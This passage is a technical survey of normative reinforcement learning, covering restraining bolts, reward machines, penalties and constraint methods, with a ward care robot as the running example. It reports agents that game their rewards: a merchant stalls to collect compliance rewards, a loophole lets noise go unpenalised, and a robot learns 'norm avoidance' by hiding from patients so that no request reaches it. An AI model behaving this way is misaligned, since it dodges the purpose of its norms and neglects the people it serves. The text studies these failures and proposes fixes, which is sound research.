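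One way to prevent the trade is to compare plans by criteria in strict order of priority. The planner first compares the chance of delivering on time, then the chance that the nurse is told within five minutes if the medicine is late, and then how soon a late dose arrives. Convenience and cleaning come last. The robot then can't make up for a lower chance of punctuality by sending a message, though the ward must still decide where other norms, such as the quiet norm, belong in the order.

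The planner should take the nurse norm into account from the start, even though it may not count the message as credit. Suppose the lift and the ramp each give the robot a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, but the lift has no radio signal. A planner that ignored the nurse norm until minute 30 might choose the lift, where the robot could get stuck and be unable to tell anyone. A planner that applies the strict order from the start chooses the ramp. As with Halder and colleagues' bands, the ward should treat very small differences in the chance of arriving on time as ties.

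## Learning to keep norms that depend on history

To choose between the main corridor and the back corridor, a planner needs an estimate of how often the main one is crowded. A robot on an unfamiliar ward has no such estimate, but it can learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes its long-run reward. With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

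In the standard setup, the reward depends only on the present situation and action, so a robot cannot learn the medicine norm from it. A robot that hands over the medicine at minute 22 and one that does so at minute 34 perform the same action in the same situation, so they earn the same reward. Discounting encourages the robot to hurry, but it doesn't create a deadline. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a delivery at minute 31 is worth 2 per cent less than one at minute 29, with no extra drop for missing the deadline at minute 30.

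Rewards that depend only on the present also lead the robot to make worse choices. At least one of the best policies for such rewards depends only on the present, so the robot has no reason to switch corridors when time is short.

### Rewards for whole histories

In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied rewards that depend on everything that has happened so far. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use their model, the non-Markovian reward decision process. It has the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function R takes a whole history of states and actions. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the histories after one, two and three steps, the value of a run is

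R(h₁) + γ R(h₂) + γ² R(h₃) + …

Nobody could list a reward for every history, so the designer writes pairs (φ, r), where φ is an LTLf formula and r is a number. At each step, the robot receives r for every formula that is true of the history so far. The product construction turns this problem into an ordinary MDP, in which the robot sees the state of each formula's automaton as well as its surroundings. The best policies for the MDP correspond to the best policies for the original problem, so any standard learning algorithm will work.

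A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions pay rewards. This one encodes the medicine norm with a limit of three steps:

| Present state | Next state and reward if the robot delivers | Next state and reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No request | No request, 0 | 3 left if a request arrives, otherwise no request, 0 |
| 3 left | No request, 0 | 2 left, 0 |
| 2 left | No request, 0 | 1 left, 0 |
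| 1 left | No request, 0 | No request, −10 |

On the trace {request}, { }, { }, { }, the machine gives a reward of −10 at the fourth entry. A robot that observes the machine's state as well as its own location can learn which corridor to take for each number of steps left. With two steps left, the expected penalty is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 in the main corridor and 0 in the back corridor. With one step left, it is 4 in the main corridor and 10 in the back corridor.

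Some LTL requirements have no equivalent reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose that at each step a robot leaves the nurses' station, visits one of two patients, Ann or Ben, and returns. It must visit both at least once, written F *ann* ∧ F *ben*. The situation at the station never changes, so such a reward consists of two numbers, one for each visit. If they differ, the robot earns the most reward by repeating the higher-reward visit forever. If they are equal, neglecting one patient earns as much reward as seeing both. A reward machine that records whom the robot has visited solves this case. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) cites more general results that no single numerical reward can capture some common goals.

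### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues call their method a restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The bolt is a set of formulas, each paired with a reward, that an authority attaches to an agent that already has its own rewards. The bolt and the agent may use different representations of the world. In one example, a robot learns to serve drinks and snacks at a party and observes only the locations of the items and guests. The bolt requires one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors, so it tracks the guests' identities, their ages and what they have received. The robot receives only the extra rewards and the automaton states from the bolt, but under general conditions it can still learn to follow the bolt's rules as far as possible.

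The bolt needs no model of the world or of the robot, but its designer must know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are, because a robot that earns 100 points for a task may ignore a bonus of 1. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to find the right scale.

The designer also has to decide when the robot receives the reward for satisfying a formula. Once the robot has delivered, F *deliver* stays true, so the robot would be rewarded again at every later step. For tasks that end, De Giacomo and colleagues add a proposition *Done*, which lets the designer limit the reward to the end of the task.

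### A merchant that stalls

A bolt with a compliance formula pays the robot even when no norm applies, because G (β → α) is true of any history without the trigger β. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues worked out the consequences for a merchant in a small game. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and can pass a rock and a tree on the way to a market. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The norm G (*tree* → ¬*extract*) forbids it to take wood, and the bolt pays r at each step that complies. The merchant has three main options:

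- **Comply:** take only ore. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Take wood:** take ore and wood. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall:** stay in the dangerous area and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, with a loss of 50 points at the end. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Complying beats taking wood only if rγ⁴ is greater than 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, which means r must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or 103.14 when γ = 0.9. Complying beats stalling only if the five extra rewards, r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴), total less than 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵. For the same γ, this requires r to be below 59.99, so no value of r meets both conditions.

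| Reward per step | Comply | Take wood | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

The figure of 103.14 assumes that a merchant who takes wood loses the reward for only one step. Read literally, the formula is false of every history after the violation, so the bolt would give no reward from then on. Complying would then be better than taking wood whenever r exceeded about 22, and any reward between 22 and 59.99 would work. But the problem returns if the merchant can stall for longer. If it could stall forever, r would have to be below 21.6, which is too low to make complying better than taking wood. A care robot could stall for a whole shift by staying in a corridor where no norm applies.

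### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues replace the rewards for compliance with penalties for violation. Their bolt subtracts r from the reward when a violation formula becomes true and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the merchant's case, complying then has a value of 75.4, taking wood has a value of 143.0 − 0.656r, and stalling has a value of −10.3. Any penalty above 103.14 makes the merchant comply, with no upper limit. The idea resembles Anderson's 1950s analysis of obligation, in which failing to do what is obligatory necessarily leads to a sanction.

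Separate penalties also help with contrary-to-duty obligations, which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni found hard to handle with compliance formulas in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a single formula joins the medicine norm and the nurse norm with "and", a robot that misses the medicine deadline has already made the formula false, so it gains nothing by telling the nurse. If each norm has its own penalty, the robot can still avoid the second penalty by telling the nurse.

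The 2024 experiments use a larger map, on which the merchant gathers wood and ore and meets bandits in dangerous areas. Without norms, it takes the route with the most resources and fights. Neufeld and colleagues trained it for 5,000 episodes with each of these sets of norms:

| Norms | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up your goods | 5 and 120 | It gave up its goods in the one area it had to cross and avoided the other |
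| Take no wood, unless you are carrying none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 when the exception applies | It took wood once |
| Reach the market before sundown | 50 | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

The third norm is an achievement obligation like the medicine norm, with sundown as the deadline. The paper shows one path for each set of norms, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. The experiments therefore show that the method can produce the right behaviour, but not how reliably.

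### One objective per norm

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues made each norm a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The agent estimates the long-run value of its actions for each norm, then takes a weighted sum of the estimates. They prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms.

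On the ward, this condition fails when a patient asks for medicine and falls asleep before it arrives, because no single action is then best for both the medicine norm and the quiet norm.

Discounting also weakens the theorem, because it makes later violations count for less, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method. With γ = 0.9, the agent would accept a 25 per cent chance of a violation in ten steps to avoid a 10 per cent chance of one now. For any γ below 1, the agent would make the same choice if the delay were long enough. A fixed penalty and discount therefore cannot make an agent maximise its chance of keeping a norm in every environment. If training consists of shifts of limited length, a designer can avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

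When norms conflict, the designer ranks them in strict order of priority. An algorithm computes every policy that is best under some choice of weights, and a linear program finds the smallest weights that make the desired policy the best.

In one test, the merchant's norm of reaching the market before sundown ranked above its norm of avoiding dangerous areas. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area on its way to the market and avoided the other.

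The market norm was more important than the danger norm but had a smaller computed weight (15.5 versus 57.5), presumably because the merchant also earns points at the market and needs little extra reason to go there. A weight therefore does not measure a norm's importance, and the designer has to recompute it if the map or the ordinary rewards change. For the norms about danger and giving up goods, the computed weights were 2.9 and 67.7, well below the 5 and 120 chosen by hand.

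The agent can also switch norms on and off because it has a separate estimate for each one. In another test, the permission to take wood began at step 15. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and took no more after that.

Finding the two weights for the market and danger norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### What counts as one violation

Once a violation formula is true of a history, it stays true, so its automaton would never leave its final state. The agent would then have no further reason to keep the norm. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation. With one-minute steps, this rule gives the following counts on the ward:

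| Behaviour | Violations counted |
|---|---|
| The medicine is one minute late | 1 |
| The medicine is three hours late | 1 |
| The medicine never arrives | 1 |
| The robot is noisy for ten minutes in the middle of the quiet hour | 10 |
| The robot is noisy from the moment the patient falls asleep until the hour ends | 1 |

After a missed deadline, the automaton's state no longer records the request, so the norm gives the robot no incentive to bring the medicine late. The robot will do so only if its ordinary rewards or another norm make it worthwhile.

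The last row of the table shows a loophole. If the robot is noisy at the very step when *doze* is true, the automaton returns to its initial state, which does not record that the patient is asleep. The robot is then not penalized for the rest of the noise. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method has a similar loophole, and both can be closed by using a proposition that stays true for the whole quiet hour.

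Lasting propositions can also make the penalty for late medicine grow with the delay. Suppose *request* stays true until the delivery, and *due* stays true from minute 30 until the delivery. The violation formula F (*request* ∧ (¬*deliver* U *due*)) then becomes true again after every reset, so a delivery at minute 34 incurs four penalties instead of one.

### Pac-Man with a deadline

The merchant's learning algorithm keeps a table with a number for every combination of state and action, which is impossible in a large environment. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks and tested two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the long-run reward of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves the policy directly in small steps. The networks' inputs were 83 features of the situation plus the automaton states.

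The environment was a version of the game Pac-Man with two ghosts. Pac-Man collects food, and after eating a power pellet it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another, an achievement obligation, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. These are the averages for PPO:

| Norms in force | Violations per game without penalties | Violations per game with penalties | Score with penalties |
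|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 3.64 | 0.005 | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | 0.73 | 0.06 | 1,441 |
| Both, with the deadline more important | 3.64 ghosts, 0.73 deadlines | 1.03 ghosts, 0.04 deadlines | 909 |

Without any norms, the average score was 1,498. When both norms apply, Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to meet the deadline, so an average of 1.03 ghosts is close to the minimum. DQN performed much worse under this conflict, missing the deadline in 41 per cent of games and winning only 18 per cent.

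Neufeld and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for two methods that need an abstract model of the game. When eating ghosts was banned, those methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, against 0.005 for PPO and 0.009 for DQN. The difference was smaller when the ban had an exception for the blue ghost, with 0.03 violations for the better of the two methods, 0.02 for PPO and 0.05 for DQN.

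The researchers could not feasibly compute exact weights for Pac-Man, and they no longer wanted a strict ranking. They argue that a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first would never drive anywhere. They tried 100 sets of penalties for each group of norms and trained five policies with each set. They then chose the set with the best overall score, which gave more important norms larger but finite weights. Moving this score closer to a strict ranking made Pac-Man meet its deadline slightly more often but break a less important norm much more often. Training a policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains 500 such policies takes about 2,500 core-hours.

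DQN could also learn each norm separately from images of the game, but this training failed when the ban and the deadline applied together. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay between Pac-Man's choices and the penalty for missing the deadline. This is worrying for a half-hour deadline. With one-second steps, the penalty is 1,800 steps away when the request arrives, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to about a hundred-millionth of its size. With one-minute steps, it is 30 steps away and is reduced to 74 per cent.

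### Learning with clocks

The spatial robustness of an STL formula depends on the highest and lowest values over a whole stretch of time, which makes it hard to use directly as a reward. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore translates the formula into an automaton with clocks. Whenever a new deadline starts, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list that the agent can see. The reward at each step depends on how much of the list is in accepting states.

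They tested the method on five simulated machines, including a cart that balances a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. Each machine had to move to a region on the right and then to one on the left, without leaving a safe range. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either region. The competing agents received robustness as their reward. Some used the last 5, 50 or 500 readings, and another used a recurrent neural network, which learns what information to retain.

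Without the 30-step deadline, the reward machine's agents soon satisfied the formula in every test run, and the competitors matched them on only one of the five machines. With the deadline, the competitors did much worse, while the reward machine's agents still always or almost always satisfied the formula. But the competitors had both a different reward and a different memory, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

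Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected total reward is 1, the maximum. This guarantee would rarely help on a ward. In their example automaton, an entry with a pending deadline earns no reward until the agent meets the deadline. A robot that always meets its deadlines but needs ten minutes for each delivery would therefore score less than 1, so the theorem would not cover it.

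The list can also overflow. In the experiments it held at most 50 entries, and the machine discarded any more, which lowered the reward. If *request* stays true until the delivery, every step of waiting adds an entry. With one-minute steps, 50 entries are enough for a half-hour deadline, but with one-second steps the list would need about 1,800.

### Limits on violations instead of fixed penalties

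A designer can also set a limit on violations and let the algorithm find the penalty. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a score to each violation of an LTL formula. The algorithm raises the penalty when the average score exceeds the limit and lowers it when the average falls below the limit.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs per method. The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of steps, and ± shows the spread between runs.

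| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a shield that blocks unsafe actions | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| LTL constraints, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| LTL constraints, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision rule only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

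The strict limit reduced the average collision rate by 45 per cent compared with plain PPO, but the spreads overlap and three runs is a small sample. The method in the last row uses no temporal formulas, yet it had a similar collision rate and the highest average route completion, so it is unclear how much the temporal logic contributed. All these cars drove badly, completing at most 27 per cent of their routes on average. In a simpler environment, plain PPO hit walls least often, at 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 and 4.7 per cent for the two versions with LTL and 12 per cent for the shield.

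A limit on the average penalty for violating a norm still allows some violations. A care robot could stay within the limit by always being late for the patient in the most distant room, as long as it was punctual for everyone else.

Makarova and Abbas keep the norm as a condition that the policy must satisfy, written in a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, a ward could require the robot to deliver within 30 steps of a request with probability at least 0.95. Their algorithm looks for a high-reward policy among those that meet the condition. It guarantees only a local optimum, so a very different policy might earn a higher reward.

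Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and prepares breakfast. Under the norms, breakfast comes after the shower on most days, and medication comes after breakfast except on fasting days. The fastest order may break these norms, and Makarova and Abbas argue that it is hard to write a single reward that properly balances speed against the norms.

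### What training gives up

When two steps are left, taking the main corridor leads to an on-time delivery 84 per cent of the time. A planner with an accurate model can compute this before the robot moves, but a learning robot has to find it out by making deliveries, some of them late. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one late delivery, it must try the main corridor 18 times in that situation, and on average it will be late for about three patients.

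Most training therefore has to happen in simulation. At one step per minute, the 20 million steps of the longest Pac-Man training runs would take 38 years on a real ward. But how well a policy learned in simulation works depends on how accurate the simulated corridors are, so the designer again needs a model of the ward, though it can be a program instead of a table of probabilities.

The theorems offer little protection during training. The result about minimising violations applies to the best policy, not to those the robot tries while learning. With a neural network, it is usually impossible to prove that training has reached the best policy. Even the well-trained Pac-Man agents ate a forbidden ghost about once in 200 games.

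A shield or guard can prevent some violations while the robot learns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shields offer strong formal guarantees, but point out that they can restrict what the agent tries. Shields are also better suited to prohibitions than to deadlines. A guard can keep a robot out of a room until it knocks, but it cannot make the robot meet a 30-minute deadline if a crowded corridor blocks its way at minute 29.

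Penalties also depend on accurate labels. In Pac-Man, the program can always determine whether the agent has eaten a ghost, while a care robot has to infer from its sensors whether a patient has fallen asleep. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels lead to undeserved or missing penalties, which can slow learning and worsen the policy.

A robot may also learn to escape a norm without breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Penalties for violations remove the merchant's reason to stall, but they give a care robot a reason to avoid requests. If the robot can be penalized for late medicine only after a patient has asked for some, it may learn to stay where no patient can reach it. The designer could also require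 the robot to visit every patient once an hour, but that norm would need a trigger the robot cannot influence, such as the clock.
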